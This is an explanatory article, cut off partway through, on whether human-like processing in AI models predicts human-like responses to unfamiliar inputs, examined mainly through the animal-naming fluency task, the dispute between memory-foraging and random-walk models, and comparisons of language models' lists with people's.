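# Whether human-like processing in AI models predicts human-like responses to unfamiliar inputs

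## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Researchers compare both the responses and the processing of artificial intelligence (AI) models with those of people. Process resemblance is similarity in how a model and a person arrive at a response. Psychologists and computer scientists have reported it for several models, usually on a limited set of familiar inputs. The question is whether it is also evidence that a model will respond as people do to unfamiliar inputs. This matters to anyone who wants to use a model in place of human participants, or to predict where a model's responses will stop looking human.

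When people name as many animals as possible in a few minutes, they tend to name related animals in a run and then switch to another group. Hills, Jones and Todd (2012) proposed that people search memory much as animals forage, staying among similar items until these run low and then jumping elsewhere. Abbott, Austerweil and Griffiths (2015), in *Random walks on semantic networks can resemble optimal foraging*, replied that an undirected walk from word to associated word produces the same pattern. Heineman, Koenen and Varma (2024), in *Towards a path dependent account of category fluency*, generated lists from both kinds of model and compared them with lists from 141 students. The students moved to a new group in 44.6% of transitions, the random walk in 44.8% and one version of the foraging model in 49.8%. The two models also overlapped about equally with people in the order of the groups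 (0.801 and 0.783, compared with 0.922 for people's own lists).

Both models could also be asked which animals belong with an okapi, an animal that few people name, and how typical an animal it is. The random walk can move only along associations that people have supplied, so it cannot reach an animal missing from those records. The foraging model uses similarities between words in ordinary text, so it can place any animal that the text mentions often enough. The two models must therefore differ on the okapi, though their lists looked almost equally human. A stricter measure, overlap with the exact sequences of words, does separate them on familiar animals. The random walk scores 0.079 and the foraging model 0.122, compared with 0.220 for people's own lists. But that version of the foraging model took its animal frequencies from the same students' lists, which gave it an advantage.

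The okapi is an example of an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which differs systematically from the inputs researchers used to train a model, fit it or compare it with people.

Most of the models at issue are language models. A language model is a neural network, a large system of simple numerical operations, that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Its behaviour depends on billions of parameters, numbers that an automatic training process adjusts using a large body of text. Nobody writes the procedure that the trained model follows, which is one reason it is so hard to work out, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

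Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen material. Centaur, for example, is a language model fine-tuned on more than ten million choices that people made in psychology experiments.

Internal activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes for each input. The parameters normally stay fixed while a model is in use, but the activations change with every word. Researchers can record and alter the activations of a model that is open to inspection.

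### Output and process

David Marr, a vision scientist, argued in 1982 that fully understanding an information-processing system requires three levels of analysis. The computational level describes the system's goal, or what it computes. The algorithmic level describes the procedure and the representations it uses. The implementational level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure. In the animal task, the goal is to produce a list of animals, the procedure might be foraging or a random walk, and the physical parts are neurons in people and computer chips in AI models.

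Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, traces parallel schemes in the work of other cognitive scientists, including Zenon Pylyshyn. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn illustrates a three-level scheme with a calculator. If its printing is faint, the explanation involves its electrical and mechanical parts. If it takes longer to compute the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, yet adds large and small numbers equally fast, the explanation has to describe its method. Saying that it computes logarithms at all relates it to mathematics. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply Marr's levels to language models on the ground that the difficulty of understanding them resembles the older difficulty of understanding the mind. One difference is that engineers know a language model's hardware very well,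 while the middle level remains obscure.

Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure, built from the same basic operations. Dawson's textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* takes both definitions from Pylyshyn and illustrates weak equivalence with ELIZA, a 1960s program that fitted users' sentences into templates and convinced some users that they were talking to a person. Buller's *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* gives a formal version of strong equivalence. The two procedures must be weakly equivalent, and every intermediate state S of one procedure must have exactly one counterpart f(S) in the other. Whenever the first procedure leads from S₁ to S₂, the second must lead from f(S₁) to f(S₂).

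No one expects a language model and a brain to match state by state. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) call Pylyshyn's standard "hard" equivalence and regard it as neither attainable nor desirable for AI. They reserve the word "strong" for a looser match on seven features of problem-solving, such as trial and revision. Their usage is not the common one, but they are right that in practice processes resemble each other to varying degrees, and that the degree depends on what researchers choose to measure.

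### Four kinds of evidence about process

The weakest evidence is a shared behavioural signature, a measurable regularity in behaviour that researchers take as a trace of the underlying process. Examples are limits on working memory and the way people adjust after an error. *Process Matters More than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) reports such signatures on 30 short tasks from 97 people and from 150 runs of three AI agents released in 2025. On 13 of the tasks, people's and agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable. The chance that a classifier given only those scores ranked a random person as more human than a random agent averaged 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5. With the signatures, the average was 0.88. In picture puzzles of the kind that websites use to screen out bots, for instance, people and agents did equally well but clicked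 the tiles in different patterns.

A differing signature is good evidence that two processes differ, but a shared one is much weaker evidence that they are the same, as the dispute over animal naming shows. Jones, Hills and Todd objected in *Hidden Processes in Structural Representations* that the random walk ran on records of which word people say first when they hear another. Those records already contain the results of human retrieval, so even a crude walk over them will look human. They add that replaying people's own lists would fit perfectly but explain nothing. The dispute continues, and Moore (2025) sides with the foraging account in *Optimal Foraging in Memory Retrieval*.

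Response times can distinguish between procedures that give identical answers. In a 1966 experiment by Saul Sternberg, participants saw a list of one to six digits, then a single digit, and decided whether it had been on the list. A search that stops at the matching digit and a search that always runs to the end of the list both give the right answer. But if the search stops at a match, a "yes" takes about half as many comparisons as a "no" on average, so the time for "yes" should rise half as steeply as the list grows. An exhaustive search predicts equal slopes, and Dawson reports that people's times fitted this prediction. However, Buller argues that such evidence can decide between procedures only if the states a theory postulates correspond to types of brain state.

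A further problem is that language models have no obvious counterpart to human reaction time. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) discusses two substitutes. One is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a word in context. The other is the length of the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Each needs a linking hypothesis, an explicit assumption about how the model's number corresponds to a human measure. Written reasoning is also a doubtful guide because it can misrepresent what produced the answer.

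Stronger evidence comes from inside the model. Representational similarity is the degree to which two systems treat the same pairs of items as alike or different. If people judge a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, a researcher can check whether the model's activations for "robin" lie closer to those for "bird" than those for "penguin" do. The score depends on which layer of the network the researcher reads, how the text is split into pieces and which measure of distance the researcher uses. Shah and colleagues warn that none of these choices is guaranteed to pick out a psychologically meaningful structure. A model may also contain a human-like arrangement of items without using it when it responds.

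Causal tests rank highest because they address that last weakness. In an ablation, researchers disable a component of the model and see whether the behaviour changes as the theory predicts. In steering, they push the activations along a chosen direction and look for the predicted effect. A mechanism that passes such a test contributes to the model's behaviour, but establishing whether people have the same mechanism still requires human evidence. The ranking is not rigid, since a well-designed timing experiment can be worth more than a loose similarity score.

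### Accuracy, robustness and agreement

Three measures of a model's responses to new inputs are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of correct responses. Robustness is how well the model's performance holds up when the inputs change. Agreement with people is how closely the model's responses match people's, including their errors.

Suppose people typically get seven of ten new yes-or-no questions right.

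| | Accuracy | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Model A answers all ten correctly | 100% | 70% |
| Model B makes the same three errors as people | 70% | 100% |
| Model C makes three errors, all on questions that people get right | 70% | 40% |

Model A answers the most questions correctly, but model B best predicts human responses. Model C is as accurate as B but predicts human responses poorly. If model B had scored 95% on familiar questions, its fall to 70% would count as poor robustness, even though its responses matched people's exactly. Studies that report only accuracy on new inputs therefore cannot answer the question, however human-like the model's process. The same pattern appears in real data. Shah and colleagues note that larger language models do not necessarily predict human reading times better than smaller ones.

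### Why a link might hold, and why it might not

We might expect human-like processing to predict human-like responses to unfamiliar inputs because the same procedure can apply to both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Someone who adds column by column and always forgets to carry will make predictable mistakes on sums they have never seen, and a model that follows the same faulty procedure will make the same mistakes. More generally, two systems that run the same procedure on the same stored knowledge must give the same responses wherever that procedure applies.

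Dawson describes an experiment along these lines, in which very simple neural networks learned to estimate the probability of a reward from combinations of cues. They did badly when the reward was unlikely and the cues signalled it only if exactly one of two was present. Dawson then gave people the same kind of task, and they were less accurate in the conditions where the networks had been less accurate. The networks were tested first, so nobody had tuned them to the human results. But such combinations may be hard for many kinds of learner, so the similar pattern of difficulty is modest evidence that people and the networks use the same procedure.

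The argument depends on two conditions. First, the model's stored knowledge has to match people's, as well as its procedure. In the comparison by Heineman and colleagues, the same random walk switched groups in 44.8% of transitions on a network of human associations and in 40.8% on a network of similarities derived from text. Second, people have to keep using the same procedure when the input is unfamiliar. People who meet something strange may stop retrieving from memory and start reasoning, in which case a perfect model of their retrieval predicts the wrong response.

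Against the link stands the fact that many procedures agree on any limited set of inputs. Buller discusses an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan, in which a computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the inputs 1 to 5, and then 126 for the input 6. An observer who had stopped at five would have guessed that it simply returns its input. Its rule could instead be

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n.

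The product is zero for each of the first five inputs and 120 for the sixth. Multiplying it by any other nonzero constant gives another rule that fits the first five observations but not the sixth, so there are infinitely many rival rules.

Evidence about process may have the same difficulty, as an example from Pylyshyn suggests. He describes a sealed box that emits electrical pulses, with a double pulse coming before a single one except after a certain longer pattern. A model could reproduce this reliable regularity exactly, but the regularity shows almost nothing about how the box works. The box is sending English in Morse code, and the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box sent French or German, the pattern would disappear. A language model could likewise produce human-like runs of animals because of the way people arrange animals in the text it learned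 from. Those runs would then not help predict its behaviour on material without that arrangement.

The two sides disagree about how far process evidence narrows the set of procedures a model could be using. Each signature, timing slope or intervention rules out some procedures that are consistent with the responses alone. Process resemblance is informative about responses to new inputs only if the remaining procedures mostly agree on those inputs. How much they agree depends on how varied the original observations were and how much the new inputs differ from the original ones, and it cannot be determined by argument alone.

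Agreement also does not require a shared process. In Flanagan's example, a second rule ends with "+ (2n − n)" in place of "+ n". A computer that follows it passes through different intermediate states but returns the same number for every input. So a model whose processing barely resembles people's may still agree with them on every input. Even if a fully shared process guaranteed agreement, the degree of resemblance could be a poor way to rank real models by how well they agree with people.

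### Three claims to keep apart

The claim that process resemblance predicts agreement may mean only that models with a more human-like process on familiar inputs also tend to agree more with people on OOD inputs. This correlation could exist without a direct connection between the two, for example because models that have learned from more human data might do better on both.

A more demanding claim is that resemblance adds information beyond ordinary fit, meaning how well a model predicts people's responses on the familiar inputs. Fit is usually cheaper to measure than process. Someone choosing between models therefore gains from process measures only if these distinguish among models that fit equally well, like the two makers of animal lists. In the simplest statistical form,

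agreement on new inputs = a + b × fit + c × resemblance,

and the claim is that c is above zero, preferably in models that played no part in estimating it.

The causal claim is that making a model's process more human-like raises its agreement with people on new inputs. Anyone who trains a model on human process in the hope of more human-like responses elsewhere relies on this claim. A correlation would not establish it, because resemblance could predict agreement only by accompanying some other cause, such as varied training data. A real effect might also be hidden in a comparison across models if those with the most human-like process were also the smallest and weakest. Testing the claim requires changing the process while keeping ordinary fit, model size and the amount of training the same. No published experiment appears to have done this and then measured agreement on unfamiliar inputs.

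## Measuring how people retrieve words from memory

In a semantic fluency task, people name as many members of a category as they can within a time limit, usually one minute. Clinicians count the correct words, leaving out repetitions. The count tends to fall in dementia, which makes the task a useful quick test, but the count gives little information about how someone found the words. If the category is animals, a person who names twelve birds gets the same score as a person who names two animals from each of six groups.

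In *Clustering and switching as two components of verbal fluency* (1997), Troyer, Moscovitch and Winocur examined the order in which people named words. They proposed that performance depends on clustering, or naming related items in a run, and switching between runs. Among 54 older and 41 younger adults, both components correlated strongly with the number of words a person named. Later findings suggest that the two are at least partly separate. Older adults switch less than younger ones, but their clusters are about as long. In *A comparison of techniques for deriving clustering and switching scores* (2022), Bushnell, Svaldi and colleagues cite evidence that people with frontal lobe damage switch less, while those with temporal lobe damage score lower on clustering, though they add that the truth is probably more complex.

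### What counts as a switch

Scoring a list requires deciding which words belong together. Troyer's scheme for animals has 22 subcategories, such as African animals and water animals, and one animal can belong to several. The switch ratio is the share of transitions that move to a new subcategory, and a cluster is a run of words between switches. A list of n words has n − 1 transitions, so if s of them are switches, the switch ratio is s / (n − 1) and the average cluster size is n / (s + 1). In a long list, the average cluster size is roughly one divided by the switch ratio. A model that matches people on one of these measures will usually come close on the other, so the two matches count as one piece of evidence.

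When animals belong to several subcategories, it can be unclear where one cluster ends and the next begins. Suppose that dog and cat count as pets, that cat and lion count as felines, and that no subcategory contains all three. If each word only has to share a subcategory with the word before it, then dog, cat and lion form a single cluster. If all the members of a cluster must share one subcategory, there is a switch before lion. Scoring software from the Austerweil Lab offers both rules, calling the first "fluid" and the second "static". To calculate the switch rate, it divides the number of switches by the list length n instead of n − 1, which makes little difference in long lists but a noticeable one in short lists.

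Hand-made subcategories also reflect the knowledge of the people who made them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Scoring of Semantic Fluency*, point out that Korean participants often name the animals of the Chinese zodiac in a run. A scheme developed for English speakers would break up that run. The scheme needed additions even for English speakers. Hills, Jones and Todd (2012), in *Optimal Foraging in Semantic Memory*, collected lists from 141 students, who named 369 different animals. Troyer's scheme covered 155 of them, so the team assigned the other 214 to subcategories using descriptions on Wikipedia. Other researchers later corrected errors in the scheme and reorganised it into 16 subcategories. Heineman and colleagues used this version and found that the students switched in 44.6% of transitions. Comparing a model with that figure requires scoring the model's lists with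 the same 16 subcategories.

Word vectors let researchers avoid hand-made categories. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program computes from a large body of text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Researchers usually measure the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and about 0 if the words are unrelated. They can use these similarities to identify switches in many ways. Kim and colleagues applied three rules to the same list of 17 animals, which began with dog, cat, horse, duck, goose, cow, spider, ant and elephant and ended with parrot.

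| Where the rule places a switch | Clusters | Switches in 16 transitions | Switch ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where similarity between neighbouring words falls below a threshold | 10 | 9 | 0.56 |
| Where similarity changes much more sharply than it has within the current cluster | 8 | 7 | 0.44 |
| Where average similarity within the cluster falls below that of randomly chosen words | 3 | 2 | 0.13 |

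The rule that produces three clusters puts everything from dog to spider in one cluster and separates spider from ant, which few people would do.

The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of rule. Kim and colleagues tried the median similarity between neighbouring words in their data, about 0.38, and the 25th percentile, about 0.25. The move from goose to cow counts as a switch only under the higher threshold. Because half of all transitions fall below the median and a quarter fall below the 25th percentile, these thresholds fix the overall switch ratio at about 50% or 25%, regardless of what people did. If a researcher set a separate median threshold for people's lists and for a model's lists, the switch ratios would match even if the model named animals at random.

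Hills and colleagues placed a switch wherever the similarity between consecutive words reached a low point, without using a threshold. In a sequence A, B, C, D, there is a switch between B and C if they are less similar than A and B and also less similar than C and D. Two neighbouring transitions cannot both be low points, so any cluster between two switches has at least two words. About 65% of the switches found this way were also switches under Troyer's scheme.

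Part of the disagreement comes from the vectors. People consider doves and pigeons similar, but the two words have quite different vectors, probably because "dove" is also a brand of soap, a symbol of peace and a past tense of "dive". Zemla and Castro (2025), in *Fine-tuning Semantic Vectors With Semantic Fluency Data*, give this example and note that hand-made categories are often better than word vectors at matching the switches participants report. They also tried to improve the vectors by adjusting the weight of each dimension to fit people's fluency lists. With the adjusted vectors, they correctly identified which of 27 categories a new person's list came from in 40.5% of cases, compared with 3.6% by guessing. The same adjustments generally failed to improve predictions on a closely related task, rating the similarity of word pairs, and for vegetables they made the predictions much worse.

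Pauses provide another way to find switches, because people tend to name the words of a cluster in quick succession and then hesitate before the next cluster. Everyone also slows down as the task goes on, so the method that Bushnell and colleagues describe treats two words as linked if the pause between them is short for that person at that stage of the list. The method needs no categories or body of text, but it may count horse and cow as linked in one person's list and as a switch in another's. If long pauses define the switches, then people pause for longer at switches by definition, so a study of pauses has to locate the switches in some other way.

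The frequency effect is the tendency for people to retrieve common words earlier, faster or more often than rare ones. It is hard to isolate because, according to Zemla and Castro, what people name also depends on properties such as typicality and the age at which they learn a word, and a word like "dog" is common, typical and learned early. Frequency counts also depend on the text they come from. When Heineman and colleagues counted words in Wikipedia, "human" was by far the most frequent animal, though it appeared in only 9% of the students' lists.

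### The foraging model

The model that Hills and colleagues fitted to the students' lists assigns a probability to every animal the student has not yet named. It uses two cues. Similarity to the last word is the local cue, because it favours nearby words, and frequency is the global cue, because it favours common animals wherever they are. The probability that animal i comes next is

P(i) = S(i)ᵃ × F(i)ᵇ / Σₖ [S(k)ᵃ × F(k)ᵇ],

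where S is similarity to the last word, F is frequency, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the candidates k. The exponents a and b are weights that the researchers fitted separately for each student. A weight of zero removes a cue, and a large weight exaggerates differences in it. Similarities came from BEAGLE, a program that builds word vectors from text, in this case 400 million words of Wikipedia. BEAGLE gives "bee" and "honey" similar vectors because they often occur together, and "bee" and "wasp" similar vectors because they occur in similar contexts. Frequencies came from the same text.

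Suppose that someone has just said "dog", that only three candidates remain and that both weights are 1.

| Candidate | Similarity to dog | Frequency | Product | Probability within a cluster | Probability at a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Cow | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Wolf | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Within a cluster, the model uses both similarity and frequency. The products add up to 0.33, so the probability of "cat" is 0.24 / 0.33, or about 0.73. At a switch, the model uses only frequency. The frequencies add up to 0.55, so the probability of "cat" is 0.3 / 0.55. "Cow" becomes twice as likely as within a cluster because its low similarity to "dog" no longer lowers its probability. "Wolf" remains unlikely because it is rare.

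Avery and Jones (2018) spell out the model in this form in *Comparing models of semantic fluency*. The original description is less clear and could mean that only similarity is used within a cluster. In that case, "wolf" would have a probability of about 0.35 after "dog" and would be much more likely than "cow". The fitted weights were also far from 1. In the switching version, the weight on similarity averaged about 5, which raises the similarity advantage of "cat" over "wolf" from a factor of 1.3 to about 4.

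Hills and colleagues compared versions of the model using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which combines the negative log-likelihood with a penalty for each fitted weight. The negative log-likelihood measures prediction error and is lower when a model gave higher probability to the words people said. The baseline model treated every remaining animal as equally likely. Frequency alone improved on the baseline by 75.5 points for the median student, and similarity alone by 70.1. Using both cues throughout improved on it by 98.6. Adding switches at the boundaries of Troyer's subcategories raised the improvement only to 100.1, while placing the switches where similarity drops raised it to 104.8.

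Most of the gain therefore came from combining the two cues, and switching between them added little. The version with Troyer's boundaries fitted 85 of the 141 students better than the version without switches. The version with similarity drops did so for 131, but this overstates its success. That version uses the words the model is supposed to predict to find the low points in similarity, then removes the similarity cue at those points, where the cue would have hurt the fit most. Troyer's boundaries also come from the students' lists, so neither version predicts when a person will switch.

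### When to leave a cluster

To explain the timing of switches, Hills and colleagues turned to the marginal value theorem, which the biologist Eric Charnov published in 1976 to describe how animals should search for food that grows in patches. Suppose that an animal spends time t in each patch and collects an amount g(t) there, and that moving between patches takes time T. Its overall rate of intake is

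R = g(t) / (t + T).

The patch becomes less productive as the animal uses it up. Setting the derivative of R to zero shows that R is highest when g′(t) = g(t) / (t + T). The left side is the rate at which the animal finds food at time t, and the right side is its average rate over the whole search. The animal should therefore leave when the current rate falls to the best average it can achieve.

Suppose, for example, that reaching a new cluster of words takes three seconds, and that the first word there takes one second to find, the second takes two, the third takes three, and so on. Someone who leaves after one word gets one word every four seconds. Leaving after two or three words gives one word every three seconds, the best possible rate. Leaving after four gives one word every 3.25 seconds, which is slightly worse because the fourth word takes four seconds to find, longer than the three-second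 average.

Applied to memory, the theorem predicts that a person's pauses will lengthen within a cluster until they reach that person's average, and that the person will then switch clusters. The students' pauses fitted this prediction when the researchers located switches using Troyer's subcategories. The first word of a new cluster took longer than average, and the second took less time than average. Pauses then lengthened but stayed at or below average until the next switch. For 132 of the 141 students, the last pause before a switch did not differ significantly from their own average, and for the other nine it was shorter.

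That last test found no difference between the two pauses, but this doesn't show that they are equal. Each student made only a modest number of switches, and a test on so few pauses can easily miss a real difference.

Hills and colleagues also found that students named about five fewer animals for each second that their last pause before a switch differed from their average. They took this as a sign that following the theorem helps. However, someone who names few animals in three minutes must have longer pauses, and long pauses tend to differ from each other by more seconds, so some of the relationship could arise even if good timing has no benefit.

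### The same pauses from a random walk

The rival account has no rule for leaving a cluster. In *Random walks on semantic networks can resemble optimal foraging*, Abbott, Austerweil and Griffiths represent memory as a semantic network, which links words that people associated with each other in recorded data. The network had 5,018 words, including 165 animals that were linked to other words. Their model simulates a random walk that starts at "animal" and repeatedly follows a random link. The model lists each animal the first time the walk reaches it.

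The researchers compared the walk with people's pauses by counting the steps the walk took to reach each new word. If the walk goes from dog to cat, back to dog and then to mouse, the list is dog, cat, mouse. The pause before "cat" is one step and the pause before "mouse" is two, because the return to "dog" adds no new word to the list. The comparison depends on the linking hypothesis that steps correspond to time.

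They ran four versions of the walk, 141 times each. The walk chose among links either with equal probability or in proportion to the strength of the association, with or without a 5% chance of returning to "animal" at each step. All four versions reproduced the human pattern, in which the first animal in a new cluster took longer than average and the second took less time. In at least 138 of the 141 walks in each version, the last pause before a switch did not differ significantly from the walk's own average.

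This happens because animals in the same cluster have many links to each other and few to the rest of the network. After entering a cluster, the walk keeps returning to animals it has already visited, so it takes more and more steps to find new ones. Eventually it leaves by chance and reaches a cluster where most animals are still new. The pauses therefore lengthen and then shorten, even though the procedure never compares the current rate of finding new animals with an average rate.

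In a further simulation, Abbott and colleagues discarded the network's individual links and kept only the membership of Troyer's clusters. At each step, the walk had a small fixed chance of moving to another cluster, and otherwise it moved to a random animal in the same one. The pause pattern appeared again, so cluster membership and random switching were enough to produce it.

The relationship between good timing and longer lists is even less informative. Abbott and colleagues also ran a random walk on BEAGLE's similarities, as Hills and colleagues had done, and it did not produce the human pattern of pauses. Yet the runs that deviated more from the supposedly optimal timing listed fewer animals.

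Abbott and colleagues connected these results to an argument that the psychologist John Anderson made in 1978, during a dispute about whether people think in mental pictures. Anderson argued that any prediction about behaviour depends on both a representation and a procedure that operates on it, so theorists who can choose both freely can always find different pairs that produce the same behaviour. Here, a simple procedure on a richly clustered network behaves like a more complex one on a less clustered space. The pause pattern rules out some combinations, such as the random walk on BEAGLE's similarities, but it cannot show which of the remaining combinations people use.

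### Putting both models on the same footing

Jones and colleagues object that the word associations already contain the results of human retrieval. They call this kind of flaw the Turk problem, after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a man hidden inside. They point out that statistical comparisons penalise a model for extra parameters in its procedure but not for complexity in its representation. A modeller can therefore make a procedure look simple by moving the difficult part into the data it runs on. They proposed building both representations from the same text and trying both procedures on each.

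Miscevic, Nematzadeh and Stevenson (2017), in *Predicting and Explaining Human Semantic Search in a Cognitive Model*, tried to meet the objection with a network that a program learned from speech addressed to children. A random walk on this network again produced the human pattern of pauses, without any data on human word associations. But the program's word meanings included features from WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts compiled by hand, so the representation still contained some human organisation. The researchers also searched for two similarity thresholds that worked, and they report that most of the networks they could have built this way do not reproduce the data.

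Avery and Jones carried out the fairest comparison of the two procedures. They used BEAGLE's similarities for both models and varied the threshold below which they removed a link. Both models reproduced the pause pattern, though the effect was small in both. The foraging model accounted much better for which animals the students named, with a median BIC (lower is better) of 357 at its best threshold, compared with 421 for the random walk. When they replaced the graded similarities with links that were simply present or absent, the difference almost disappeared (432 and 435).

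This supports the foraging model over that particular random walk, but switching may not be the reason. The foraging model multiplies its two cues and can sharpen each with a fitted weight. The random walk averages them, and its only fitted parameter is the chance of jumping back to "animal". In the example above, an average could never give "cat" a probability above 0.55, its value on frequency alone, while the foraging model gives it 0.73. This difference in how the models combine cues could explain some of the foraging model's advantage. The original results from Hills and colleagues are consistent with this, since combining the cues improved the fit far more than switching between them did.

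Moore concludes that newer word vectors can approximate human foraging without a complex rule for accepting or rejecting candidate words, and takes this as support for Hills and colleagues. The result does favour representations learned from text over records of human associations. But it also fits much of what the random-walk side argued, which was that a simple search can succeed on a good representation.

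### Generating whole lists

Most of these comparisons test how well a model accounts for lists that people have already produced. At each step, the model receives the person's own previous word, so its mistakes never accumulate. Heineman and colleagues first repeated this kind of test. The foraging model reproduced the peak at switches, with or without an extra cue for subcategories, and so did a language model's uncertainty about the next animal. The researchers then made each model generate complete lists from its own earlier words, a form of open-loop simulation.

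They scored the lists with BLEU, a measure from machine translation research. It calculates the proportions of single words, pairs and triples in a generated list that also appear in the human lists, and combines the three into one number. It measures overlap in exact sequences when applied to the animals themselves, and overlap in the order of the groups when applied to their subcategories.

With frequencies from Wikipedia, the foraging model scored 0.062 for exact sequences, below the random walk's 0.079, and it switched in only 32.8% of transitions. It outperformed the random walk only when it used frequencies from the students' own lists, which comes close to the Turk problem that the foraging model's supporters had objected to.

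Heineman and colleagues then added a third cue, the chance that people move from one subcategory to another, which they also estimated from the students' lists. This raised the score for exact sequences from 0.122 to 0.182, closer to the 0.220 of people's own lists. But the model now switched in 21.4% of transitions, less than half the human figure, and its runs averaged 4.5 animals, compared with 2.1 for people. This version produced the most human-like sequences of these network models even though its switch ratio was the least human-like. Ranking the models by switch ratio would have put the random walk first, because it matched people almost exactly on that measure, but its sequence score was less than half that of the best model.

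How a model chose from its probabilities also made a large difference to its score. The foraging model with two cues scored 0.21 when it always took the most probable animal and 0.06 when it chose animals roughly in proportion to their probabilities. Heineman and colleagues conclude that people switch deliberately and that random walks do not reproduce category fluency. However, a model can get a high BLEU score by producing a typical list, without capturing how lists vary from person to person. A model that always takes the most probable animal produces the same list every time it starts from the same point, unlike people, but the very common sequences in that list overlap with many human lists. With the third cue, this method scored 0.23, slightly higher than people's own lists.

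### Evidence from the brain

Since several procedures can produce similar lists and pauses, researchers have also looked for signs of switching in the brain. For *Neural evidence of switch processes during semantic and phonetic foraging* (2023), Lundin, Brown and colleagues scanned 30 people while they named members of a category or words beginning with a given letter. Lundin told Medical Xpress (2023) that the team located switches using computed distances between words in meaning and sound, and participants' own reports. The hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, and the back of the cerebellum were more active during switches than within clusters.

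The difference remained when the researchers controlled for how related the words were and how long people paused between them, both of which could differ at switches. Activity in these regions also rose in the run-up to a switch. A random walk follows the same procedure at every step, which gives no obvious reason for a separate signal at switches, so the result favours an account with two processes. It does not establish that people leave a cluster at the optimal moment. The rise before a switch might also reflect the growing effort of searching a nearly exhausted cluster, which happens in both accounts.

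Recordings from electrodes inside the brain also suggest that the hippocampus takes part in the search. In *Foraging in conceptual spaces* (2025), patients performed a fluency task, and slow rhythmic (theta) activity in the hippocampus grew stronger while they searched for concepts. Many theories would probably predict that the hippocampus contributes to memory search, so this finding does less to separate the two accounts than a contrast between switching and clustering.

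### Where the two accounts would differ

The ordinary fluency task may never settle the dispute, because both models can reproduce its main patterns. Abbott and colleagues suggested letting people ask for a hint, such as the name of another animal, whenever they want one. If people monitor their progress as the marginal value theorem requires, they should ask for a hint when their pauses reach the average length. Nothing in a random walk would tie requests to that moment.

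The theorem also implies that people should stay longer in a cluster when the next one takes longer to reach. In the earlier illustration, doubling the travel time from three seconds to six makes it best to leave after three or four words instead of two or three. In a walk with a fixed chance of leaving, the length of stay would not change. Another possible test is to vary the kind of category. Hambric, Jones and Kumar have extended the fluency task from categories such as animals to thematic and improvised ones.

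Experiments on other kinds of search give some reason to doubt that the theorem would pass such tests. Abbott and colleagues cite experiments in which people searched simulated environments for resources. People stayed longer where resources were plentiful, as foraging theory predicts. But they tended not to leave when the theorem says they should, because when they left depended on the quality of the current patch and not on their average rate of finding resources across the whole environment.

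## Whether language models retrieve words the way people do

Language models list animals in runs of related ones, as people do, even though nobody gives them a rule for moving from one group to the next. Researchers have compared these runs with people's, looked at what happens inside the models when a run ends, and tried to make the models switch groups on demand. Other evidence comes from reading and from memory for word lists, which psychologists have studied in people for decades.

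### How similar the lists are

In *Emerging Human-like Strategies for Semantic Memory Foraging in Large Language Models*, Lacosse, Duarte and colleagues (2026) tested Llama models of four sizes, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. They gave the models the first animal from a person's list and asked them to continue the list. After discarding every list with an invalid name, they had 681 lists from people and 2,285 from the models.

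The probabilities of moving from one category of animal to another correlated at 0.70 between people and models. This is a strong correlation, but any process that favours well-known animals would produce some of it, because categories with many such animals would come up often. A human ceiling, such as the correlation between two groups of people, would show how much the models could improve.

People switched categories more often than the models did, with a mean switch ratio of 0.55 compared with 0.40. People named about 1.8 animals in a row from the same category, and models named about 2.5. The comparison is fair because the team scored both sets of lists with the same categories, but the figures depend heavily on which categories are used. Some of the human lists came from the 141 students whose switch ratio was 0.446 when Heineman and colleagues scored their lists with 16 subcategories.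 Heineman and colleagues also found that a language model tends to stay within a category. When they generated lists with a language model alone, they had to add a global cue to trigger switching.

One possible explanation is that the models choose words too cautiously. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero the model takes the most probable word, and at higher settings it picks less probable words more often. Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández (2026), in *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at eight temperatures from 0 to 1. They compared the models' lists with those of 82 people who had named animals for three minutes. To make the models' lists more varied, they asked each model to play someone in one of 30 occupations.

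The researchers turned the lists into vectors and measured the average distance, or step, between successive animals, how unpredictable the order of large and small steps was, and how widely the animals spread around the centre of the list. People scored higher than all three models on every measure. The researchers had expected the models to take larger and less predictable steps than people, because earlier studies had found that models' animals were more scattered.

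Changing the temperature removed some of these differences, but Paris-Colombo and colleagues conclude that no setting reproduced the whole human profile. Claude resembled people in step size and unpredictability at 0.75 and 0.90, but in spread only at 0.60. GPT-4o's lists were more concentrated than people's at every temperature. Gemini may have come closest at 0.60, where its step size and spread did not differ significantly from people's. These partial matches are weak evidence, because a comparison based on 30 occupations at each setting can easily miss a real difference. The role-playing also makes it hard to know how the models would have compared if the researchers had simply asked for animals.

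### Following people's lists

Researchers can also feed a person's list to a model and record what it computes before each word. Lacosse and colleagues did this with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and found that it assigned a lower probability to the word the person said at switches. The difference was small, about 0.18 standard deviations.

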